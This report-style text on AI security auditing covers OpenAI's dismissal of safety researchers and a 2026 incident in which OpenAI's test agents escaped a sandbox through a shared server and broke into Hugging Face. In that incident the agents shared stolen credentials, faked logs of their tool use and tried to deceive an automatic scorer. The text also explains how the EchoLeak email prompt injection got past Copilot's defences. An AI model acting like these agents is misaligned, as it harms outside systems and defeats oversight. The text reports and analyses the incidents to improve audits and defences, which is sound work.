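Voluntary commitments may gain some legal force indirectly. If a large developer includes the accord's commitments in the framework it must publish in California, it could face penalties for misleading the public about whether it follows them. Customers can check the framework for these commitments, because a developer that leaves them out takes on less legal risk.

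### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, published that month, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

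The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

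The public record does not settle who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, because a well-meaning researcher could do serious damage by sending an evaluator details that would help a thief. But if staff cannot tell which conversations are allowed, the cautious ones will say nothing, and the evaluator will hear only what managers have approved. That would make it hard to reach AAL-2, which requires auditors to rely less on the company's statements.

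Developers can reduce uncertainty about what employees may tell an outside evaluator by setting the rules before the assessment begins. The contract can name the employees who may speak to the evaluator without a manager present, list the material they may share, specify the channel they must use, and give them someone outside their department to ask when they are unsure. It should also protect employees who follow these rules from punishment if the evaluator's report is unfavorable to the company.

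## Incidents before and after release

In the summer before it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI let METR study one of its security failures. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face published an account first. OpenAI followed with a technical report on 26 August, and METR published its findings the same day with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Readers can compare the three accounts, which is rarely possible after a security incident.

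### Before release: how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents could reach a shared server, Artifactory, which supplied software packages and had its own internet connection.

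Agents had started to misuse this server in the spring. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team notices the notes and the forbidden internet access |
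| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server | None until July |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious scanning of the network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the server fail | Responders discover the intrusion, take the server offline and revoke credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server | |
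| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | None recorded |
| 10 July | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that it found on the internet | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts them out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
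| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI reports unusual use of credentials | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | It informs Hugging Face, then the public |

The security tool raised the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly traced it to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the activity. When the server failed a week later, the leaders of the response still did not understand why the message board mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it.

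In early July, responders repaired the flaw they had found. They removed a credential that many agents shared and blocked the vulnerable functions. Within two days of the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. The sandbox still depended on a server with internet access, so one more mistake in that server was enough to let agents out.

The alert that exposed the incident came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind.

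### The scale of the attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first of those machines to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so an organisation that reviews its logs once a day could miss all of this activity.

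*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

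Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A few agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

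### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI ran the tests without several protections that its customers' systems have. It later checked what those protections would have done.

| Safeguard | Status during the tests | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous cybersecurity work | Switched off to measure the models' full ability | They would have flagged the high-risk outputs |
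| Production instructions and software around the model | Replaced by simpler versions | They can cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold |
| Automatic review of risky actions by a second model | Not in use | It would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

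Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to switch off filters, but not to switch off monitoring. A program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't have to change what the agent does, so OpenAI could have left monitoring on and still measured the agent's ability.

OpenAI states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident. But ExploitGym's tasks require models to attack software, so a filter against attacks should also flag much of the assigned work. OpenAI does not report whether the filter could distinguish an attack on a test program from one on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was outside their remit.

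The finding about monitoring is more useful, because an extra day might have been enough to prevent the break-in. However, it applies to the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after investigators had used hindsight to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

### Where the accounts differ

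In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face inferred the same motive from the traces the agents left. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' own reasoning and concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

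OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, largely accepts this explanation. It adds that OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone. The motive affects the remedy, because keeping test solutions off the internet would deter agents from copying them but would do nothing about agents that already have the answers and are trying to hide how they got them.

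The accounts also seem to conflict over the agents' records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases they found were small experiments. One possible explanation is that the logs accurately stored false reports from the agent's computer. If so, OpenAI's statement is true only in a narrow sense, and an investigator would need a second record made outside that computer.

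Both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, with little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people. The agents wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning, which is why monitoring that reasoning looks so effective in hindsight. A model that hid its intentions in its reasoning would be harder to catch.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know which. OpenAI's list of key events does not mention the stoppage. It greatly weakened the attack before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and no safeguard is known to have caused it.

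### Limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood had unusually good access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and questioned nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

But OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, its response and its planned repairs. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

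The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, its description of an agent's request to change Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the request was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies, but are not confident that they would have detected them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argues that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI had this control and could refuse future access. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders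 in. The objection is fair about the scope, but on the questions they were allowed to answer, the investigators published findings about motive and altered transcripts that OpenAI's technical report lacks or appears to contradict.

OpenAI's account also leaves out the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms. The instructions were to use one specified weakness in the target program, with a warning that other methods would fail.

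### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI announced changes to its security, its response to alerts and the training of its models:

- Network access: high-risk tests may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service.
- Isolation: untrusted code runs in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls.
- Monitoring: software must examine the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
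- Alerts: the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. After the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Responsibility: clearer rules will settle which teams respond, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.
- Security testing: OpenAI's own models will regularly attack its research systems to look for weaknesses.
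- Training: models will earn rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken, and will learn to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The rule on severe alerts may be the most valuable of these. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops a test unless someone can show that it is harmless.

It is harder to tell how much of the plan was in place when OpenAI published it. The technical report lists tools under "Changes made" that OpenAI was still developing, such as one to halt a whole category of tests at once. Automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert was also unfinished. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a reason to value the changes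 in training, but they are the hardest to verify because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### After release: the intrusion from Hugging Face's side

For Hugging Face, this was an attack on a service in public use. It was also an attack on the AI supply chain, because other companies build products from the models Hugging Face hosts.

The agents entered through the software that processes datasets uploaded by users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset could make this software run an attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into other internal systems. The software should have treated every uploaded file as potentially hostile and processed it where a successful attack could do little harm. The machines that ran the software should not have given access to credentials for more important systems.

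Detection worked better. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security records, and it detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The agents had about 58 hours between the first confirmed leak of the company's data, early on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

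By 16 July, five days after that first leak, Hugging Face had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had taken. It found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software packages were clean. The package check was necessary because the agents had changed one private code repository and proposed a further change, though nothing from it reached a released product. If the agents had been able to alter public models, they might also have replaced the hashes published on the same site.

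When Hugging Face gave the attack records to commercial AI models during its investigation, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

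### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. An outsider could make Copilot leak private data by sending an employee a single email with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection and a measure that removes links.

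Copilot could not reliably prevent text written by outsiders from making it send out private information. The classifier had to recognise malicious text, which attackers can reword to avoid detection. A rule that stops the assistant from sending data outside the company while it handles an outsider's email would not depend on recognising the attack, but it would also block some useful tasks.

Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which took nearly five months to fix it. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after finding further weaknesses in May. Its early attempts to block the attack in each affected application failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and attackers had many possible routes.

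It helped that Aim Security kept the flaw private while Microsoft worked on it, and that the fix then reached every affected product automatically. But users of the loading tools discussed earlier had to install the repairs themselves.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do, not whether one happened. The reliability of Microsoft's statement depends on whether its records would have shown an attack, since a leak through an assistant's ordinary functions may look much like normal use.

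| | Hugging Face, 2026 | EchoLeak, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control | Isolation of software that processes uploads; tighter limits on credentials | A dependable barrier between outsiders' emails and private data |
| What worked | Automated detection; checks on published software | Private reporting by researchers; automatic installation of the fix |
| Time to detection | Access ended about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak | Unknown; researchers found the flaw in January |
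| Time to repair | Entry points closed within five days of the first leak | Nearly five months from the report |

Hugging Face could close particular routes of attack in conventional software, while Microsoft had to change how an AI system handled an almost unlimited variety of text. Given the limits of filters and retraining, the difference in repair times is to be expected. Urgency probably also mattered, because Hugging Face was responding to a real attacker and Microsoft, as far as it knew, was not.

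### Monitoring in use

Some misuse becomes visible only when a provider compares many requests. OpenAI, for example, has banned accounts connected to covert influence campaigns.

A single request for a news article looks harmless, so a provider has little reason to block it. An account's behaviour over time can reveal more, and a provider can search its accounts for suspicious patterns. Outsiders can't search for these patterns when someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

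Such bans show that a provider can detect some campaigns, but not how quickly it does so or how many it misses. To judge the monitoring, an auditor would also need the time between an account's first misuse and its ban, the number of users banned by mistake, and the results of trials in which testers imitate a campaign.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of the literature from 2025. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents and how to study systems in the field. The consultancy iason lists problems from the report, including logs scattered across several systems, gradual changes in a model's performance, a shortage of reliable data for comparison, and privacy concerns. The report covers difficulties that practitioners and researchers have described, but does not measure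 how often monitoring fails.

If a hidden instruction in an email causes the retailer's assistant to pay a refund, the email provider has a record of the message, the model builder has the assistant's output, and the payment company has the transaction. Unless all three records share an identifier, or at least accurate times, an investigator may be unable to show that the email caused the refund. The retailer can solve much of this problem by attaching one reference number to each customer request and passing it to every system involved.

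Even OpenAI's records made the attack difficult to reconstruct. The transcripts it gave METR and Redwood had start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to estimate. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the test computers had reset and erased it. The attack spread across several groups of servers in half a day, so investigators may need to know the order of events within an hour to tell whether a control worked.

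### Incidents that nobody reports

The public knows so much about the July attack because the company that the agents broke into detected the intrusion and disclosed it. Earlier, on 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to the internet there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the later break-in. It disclosed the May activity only in August, after the July attack had led it to search its records.

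METR had documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few companies have published anything as detailed as the August reports. Most incidents probably go unreported, either because nobody detects them or because the organisation sees no benefit in disclosure, but nobody can calculate the share without counting the undisclosed incidents. The reporting duties in the EU's rules for the most capable models and in California's SB 53 would not normally cover a retailer whose assistant had paid a false refund.

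Reported cases are still good evidence of how failures happen. The OpenAI reports show in detail how a shared server, an impossible task and an alert that no one acted on together allowed agents to escape a sandbox. One well-documented case proves that this can happen, and other developers can check whether their systems have the same weaknesses.

Counts of reported cases are much less useful for estimating how common such failures are. If public reports rise from 10 one year to 20 the next, there may be twice as many incidents. It is equally possible that there were 200 incidents in both years and companies reported 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second. By increasing the share of incidents that companies report, new disclosure rules could make AI look more dangerous even if they make it safer.

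The choice of denominator can also change how widespread the behavior appears within a single incident. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that used the message board made up 6%, and a larger total would lower that share. Yet more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. These figures suggest that most agents never became involved, but that an agent which found the others was very likely to follow them.

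METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A useful log would also record how many tests the company ran. If a company has 12 incidents in 40,000 tests one quarter and 12 in 10,000 the next, its incident rate has quadrupled even though the count is the same.

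## Question sets for auditors and how they have been tried out

Several groups have written question sets for auditors, often by turning the recommendations in existing frameworks into questions. In trials, these questions have prompted useful conversations, but few trials checked whether the answers were true. Even a true answer can be incomplete. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in late June 2026 whether it investigated security alerts, the company could honestly have said yes, because responders had traced the alert of 27 June to its source, but that answer would have left out that the test continued anyway.

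### CSIRO's question bank

The CSIRO researchers built their Responsible AI Question Bank from five of the 16 frameworks they had reviewed: those of NIST, the EU (ALTAI), Microsoft, Canada and New South Wales. They extracted 382 questions and merged those on similar topics, which left 293. Where a framework was too general, they wrote more detailed questions. They later added ten questions from the EU AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001. After further revision, the bank has 245 questions in 26 risk categories.

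Each question has a level and a stage. Level 1 is for executives, level 2 for managers and level 3 for technical staff. The stage is the point in the system's life, from planning to operation, when an assessor should ask the question. An assessor can therefore choose a few dozen questions that suit the person's role and the system's current stage.

Security shares a heading with privacy, which has 47 questions in three categories: privacy protection, data protection and data quality management. None of these categories is specifically about stolen weights or attacks on the model. Some security questions appear elsewhere, including in a set that Lee and colleagues compiled for AI agents, and they vary in how easily an auditor could check the answer:

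- "Do you review existing privacy/cybersecurity policies", or have a way to evaluate and document security and privacy risks? Because of the "or", a company that has reread its policy can say yes without having examined any system.
- "Does the agent monitor and control adversarial inputs", along with harmful outputs? Any filter would justify a yes, however easily attackers get past it.
- Does the agent "verify the provenance of the components"? An auditor can check this by asking for a list of components and a dated hash comparison for each.

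Questions at higher levels are not always more testable. For example, it is hard to imagine a company failing the level 3 question "Do you have initial ideas for mitigations?"

Lee and colleagues suggest checking compliance with the EU AI Act by counting yes answers to 21 questions, even though they warn that yes/no questions encourage box-ticking. A score of 21 means full compliance, and users choose the minimum score for partial compliance. A company that has no cybersecurity but meets every other requirement would score 20, the same as a company whose only failing is not registering its system in the EU database.

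### Trials with eight projects and 28 companies

In early 2023 the researchers tried the question bank on eight AI projects at a national research organisation in Australia. They selected three to five questions for each of eight ethical principles and interviewed project leaders, often with other senior members of the team. Each interview lasted 90 minutes, including ten for introductions and closing remarks, which left only two to three minutes per question if the interviewers asked every selected question. They returned a few months later with more detailed questions.

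The most serious risks concerned accountability, mainly because projects had not properly recorded who was responsible for what. Answering the questions also led people to consider risks they had overlooked, such as when the leader of a drug-discovery project realized he or she had not thought about who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories. This was a useful finding about intellectual property, but the trial provides little evidence about security. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not compare the question bank with an ordinary risk assessment.

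Participants said there were sometimes too many questions and that some did not suit their project's stage, so the question bank now assigns questions to stages. The project leaders were also researchers and could answer at all three levels. Lee and colleagues caution that people on commercial projects may know only their own part of the work, so an auditor would have to interview more people.

The second trial, from April 2023 to April 2024, was part of a project to help investors judge companies' use of AI. It involved 28 companies, and the researchers tailored five to ten questions for the interviews. The finished assessment for investors has 42 questions, with measurements to supplement the yes/no answers. One measurement is the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders. Since companies may not report every incident, an investor should also ask how many incidents each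 company detected.

Investors and industry experts wanted instructions for judging the companies' answers. The researchers have written these for the investors' version, but not yet for the whole question bank. They cite favourable feedback and more than 1,000 downloads of the report in its first week as signs of success, though neither shows that the companies' answers were accurate.

### One control, three roles

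An audit question for the company that trains a model may not apply to the retailer that rents it, so the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published separate auditing guidelines for each role in June 2026 with version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix. They include *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

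Control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor looks for different evidence in each role:

| Role | What the auditor should check under A&A-02 |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Outside reports or certificates, if available; whether they cover training, data pipelines and deployment; whether independent auditors verified the repairs |
| Application provider | Whether outside reports covered AI-specific risks; separate audits of the cloud hosting; records of red-teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists |
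| Customer | Whether the customer relies solely on its providers' audits; whether assessments cover its own settings; whether the people who manage the AI can influence the assessor |

The customer's row would help the retailer, because the model builder's certificate does not cover the refund tool. The model provider's row is weaker, because under this control only application providers have to show independent attack tests. Another control, AIS-05, requires adversarial testing of models, but the model provider's own staff could do it.

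Dividing the work by role works less well for AIS-09, on filtering inputs. The wording is almost the same for all three roles, and each must red-team regularly. A small shop that buys a finished assistant may have neither the staff to attack it nor any way to change its filters.

For customers that use agents, AIS-11 covers policies, training, approvals, monitoring and suppliers' documentation. The retailer could meet all of these requirements without anyone testing whether the assistant can be talked into an unauthorised refund. That test would come under AIS-10, which covers outputs, so an auditor who reviews agents should use both controls.

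One of the best procedures in the guidelines, under AIS-04, is for model providers. The auditor obtains a list of every model developed or modified during the audit period and compares it with the training logs, so a developer could not hide an untested model just by leaving it off the list. The auditor then confirms that each model in a sample underwent adversarial testing before release. However, the guidelines do not specify how many untested models would mean failure. Much of the other wording, such as "regularly" and "adequate coverage", is as vague as NIST's "regular tracking". The Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to use professional judgement.

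### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a complete assessment for outside assessors. The assessor identifies who leads, designs, develops, deploys and uses a system, and who is affected by it. The assessor then interviews these people, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The assessor rates process and results separately.

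The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor had too little access to judge. The other three mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. The separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it prevents a company that withholds its records from receiving a pass.

The researchers tried the process on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging documents, which the firm had already retired, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They learned that the firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. One employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". Both projects had also lost knowledge as staff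 changed.

These are real problems that a test of the model alone would probably have missed. But the researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation that their method requires, so they could test the interviews much better than the ratings of results. They also rated the first system on a scale they had designed using that system, so only the second system was a fresh test of the scale.

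Six experts saw a ten-minute presentation of the process but had not used it. They generally expected it to work, though some worried that assessors would reach inconsistent judgements. One expert could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently have little incentive to volunteer. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the research centre that helped to fund the study.

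### Whether the logs exist

Auditors can answer many of their questions only from logs, which must be set up before the audit period begins. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about what to log and examined the code of the 85 projects mentioned earlier.

Only 22 people answered the survey, 0.8% of those invited. Eighteen of them agreed that an audit of reliability and safety needs logs of the methods that protect sensitive data, but the question began "Do you agree", which may have encouraged people to say yes. When asked which measurements they actually considered, documented or logged, 20 chose accuracy and similar measures of performance, and only one chose the performance of encryption. These answers are more informative because they concern what people do.

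The code supports the same conclusion. In a sample of 340 logging statements, 73.2% recorded no measurement, and many of these were general debugging messages. Of 5,733 calls to specialised responsible-AI software, only 55, in three projects, concerned security and safety. The count would miss ordinary protections such as password checks, so the other 82 projects may still have had some security.

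Foalem and colleagues propose a logging plan, but its security part covers only the type of encryption and how long the encryption takes. Those records would not help the retailer find out whether a hidden instruction in an email had caused a refund.

### Scoring controls from 0 to 3

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces yes-or-no answers with scores of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and describes what earns each score for each of its 62 controls. For audit trails, a project gets 0 for having none, 1 for fragmented records, 2 for central records, and 3 for records that nobody can alter and that the organisation keeps for at least a year. For vulnerability scanning, a project gets 2 for scheduled scans and 3 if the scans also block unsafe changes to the code.

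Software then combines the scores to estimate how feasible each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue would be. A defence may need several essential controls, and it may also have alternatives of which one is enough:

strength of defence = the lower of (weakest essential control, strongest alternative)

If the essential controls score 3 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the strength is 1. An attack receives the highest feasibility rating, 3, if any of its core defences has a strength of 0.

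The researchers applied the method to five open-source projects. They could score only 15 of the 62 controls from public files, and they gave 0 wherever they found no evidence. They then recalculated the ratings as if each project had perfect scores on up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning and plans for incidents.

| Project | Attack techniques rated most feasible, of 54 | After the assumed improvements |
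|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 42 | 38 |
| cassava-example | 54 | 43 |

Every project still had techniques with the highest rating, because other core defences were missing. This is a reason not to spend all the effort on controls that are easy to document. The researchers also made two real improvements to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic list of software components and automatic code scanning. In each copy, the rating changed for only one of the 54 techniques.

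The table does not measure how easy these projects are to attack. A score of 0 can mean either that a control is absent or that its records are private, and an auditor should distinguish the two. The scores rest mostly on files that describe or configure a control, so they are evidence of its design but not of its operation.

Two assessors independently scored 15 controls on two of the projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores, and 11 of the 12 disagreements were by a single level. In seven of the disagreements, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave a higher score, and the difference between 0 and 1 can decide whether an attack gets the highest rating. Huang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they consider single-level differences unlikely to affect the results much. They proved that their software applies its rules consistently, but this does not help if the assessors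 enter different scores.

Disagreements were most common where a document described a practice but no separate record showed that anyone enforced it. Describing acceptable evidence more precisely would probably help more than using a finer scale.

### What makes a good audit question

The weaknesses in these question sets suggest four things that a good audit question should specify:

- The control. "Adversarial inputs" could refer to a filter, a limit on attempts or staff who read the logs, and a company will naturally choose the one that works best.
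- The period. With dates, the auditor can check whether the control kept working.
- The evidence. People forget, leave or know only part of a system, as the interviews showed, so the question should specify which records the company must produce. If possible, the auditor should compare them with a source the company does not control.
- The result that counts as failure. The auditor and the company should agree on this before anyone sees the records, or they may be tempted to excuse whatever they find.

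One of CSIRO's questions for agents meets none of these conditions fully: "Does the agent have a logging function to record interactions or data?" The retailer could say yes if its assistant recorded only the time of each conversation. For an audit of refunds, a better version would be:

*For every refund the assistant paid between 1 July and 30 September, show the log entry containing the customer's message, the model version, the command to the payment software and, for refunds above £50, the name of the employee who approved it. The control fails if any refund on the payment company's statement has no complete log entry, or if anyone who runs the assistant can alter or delete entries.*

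The auditor starts from the payment company's statement because missing entries can't be found from the log alone. Suppose the statement lists 1,840 refunds and the log has complete entries for 1,831. The control has failed, and the auditor has nine payments to investigate. The cause may be a software fault or an attacker who found a way to pay refunds without leaving a record.

A limit of zero is reasonable here because software can compare every refund with the log. For a task people do by hand, such as reviewing alerts within an hour, the company might allow a few late reviews a month, provided it sets the number in advance.

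Precise questions take longer to write and may suit only one system. They can also be too narrow, since the retailer could pass this one even if nobody read the log. A large question bank such as CSIRO's still helps auditors choose topics, but they have to add the dates, records and limits for the system under review.

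## Questions to ask before release

Suppose a group of four hospitals is about to give 3,000 clinical staff a document assistant. It searches discharge letters, referrals and treatment guidelines, answers questions about them and drafts new letters. The group's IT team built it on a bought model, which the supplier runs on its own servers. Forty clinicians have used it for two months in a pilot with real patient letters. (The hospital group is fictional, and so is all the evidence about it.)

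A hospital's auditor should ask about patient data before the pilot, because a badly protected system can leak a psychiatric report even with only 40 people using it. The hospital can't undo that leak, whereas a retailer can recover a false refund.

Twelve questions cover the period up to release. Many of the controls behind them come from UK NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), published with partners in 16 other countries. The guidelines are mainly for organisations that build on a hosted model or an outside service, as the hospital group does. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) also cover the whole lifecycle, and the companion guide collects practical measures without prescribing them. Many of the tests come from OWASP, the software-security group, whose AI Testing Guide lists 32 tests,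 from supply-chain tampering to leaks of sensitive data. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has detailed procedures.

These documents leave the organisation to set most pass marks. The limits in the tables below are suggestions, which the auditor and the organisation should adjust in advance. Nobody has yet tried these twelve questions as a set.

### Components, origin and access

| Question | Control | Evidence to demand | Test | Failure |
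|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in this release, and who owns each part? | Inventory | A dated list of models, datasets, instructions, tools and credentials, with a named owner for each | Compare the list with the code, suppliers' invoices and a day of network traffic | The system uses something that is not on the list, or an owner has left |
| Where did the data come from, and who could change them? | Records of origin; limits on who can add or edit data | The source of each dataset and everyone who can change it | Trace 25 documents to their source; try to add one from an account without permission | A document has no known source, or the addition succeeds |
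| Are the models and code the ones their makers published? | Signatures, hashes and scans before installation | Dated verification records and scan results | Verify the installed files again; change one byte in a copy and try to install it | Verification fails, or the altered copy installs |
| Who can read or copy the weights? | Access list; approval of exports | Access logs, approvals and a list of all copies | Log in with an unlisted account; search backups for copies | The login succeeds, or an unlisted copy turns up |

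The UK NCSC and CISA expect an organisation to know where its AI assets are, track their versions and protect them. They count prompts, logs and user feedback as assets. One easily missed entry in the hospital's inventory is a small free model that turns letters into lists of numbers so the assistant can search them by meaning. Because the model is free, it won't appear on an invoice, and the auditor has to search the code for it. The searchable index it produces needs an entry too, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct parts of the letters from the numbers.

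The auditor should ask whether the data came from trustworthy sources and whether only authorised staff had access to it, questions that Breier, Baldwin and colleagues already raised in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020). To check the answers, the auditor should request records and then try to add a document to the data.

The hospital may never see the model's training data, but it can check the letters in its own index. Outside practices email referrals to the hospital, and the software indexes them automatically. Anyone who can send a referral can therefore add text to the model's input, including hidden instructions. The list of people who can change the data has to include these outsiders, even though none of them has a hospital account.

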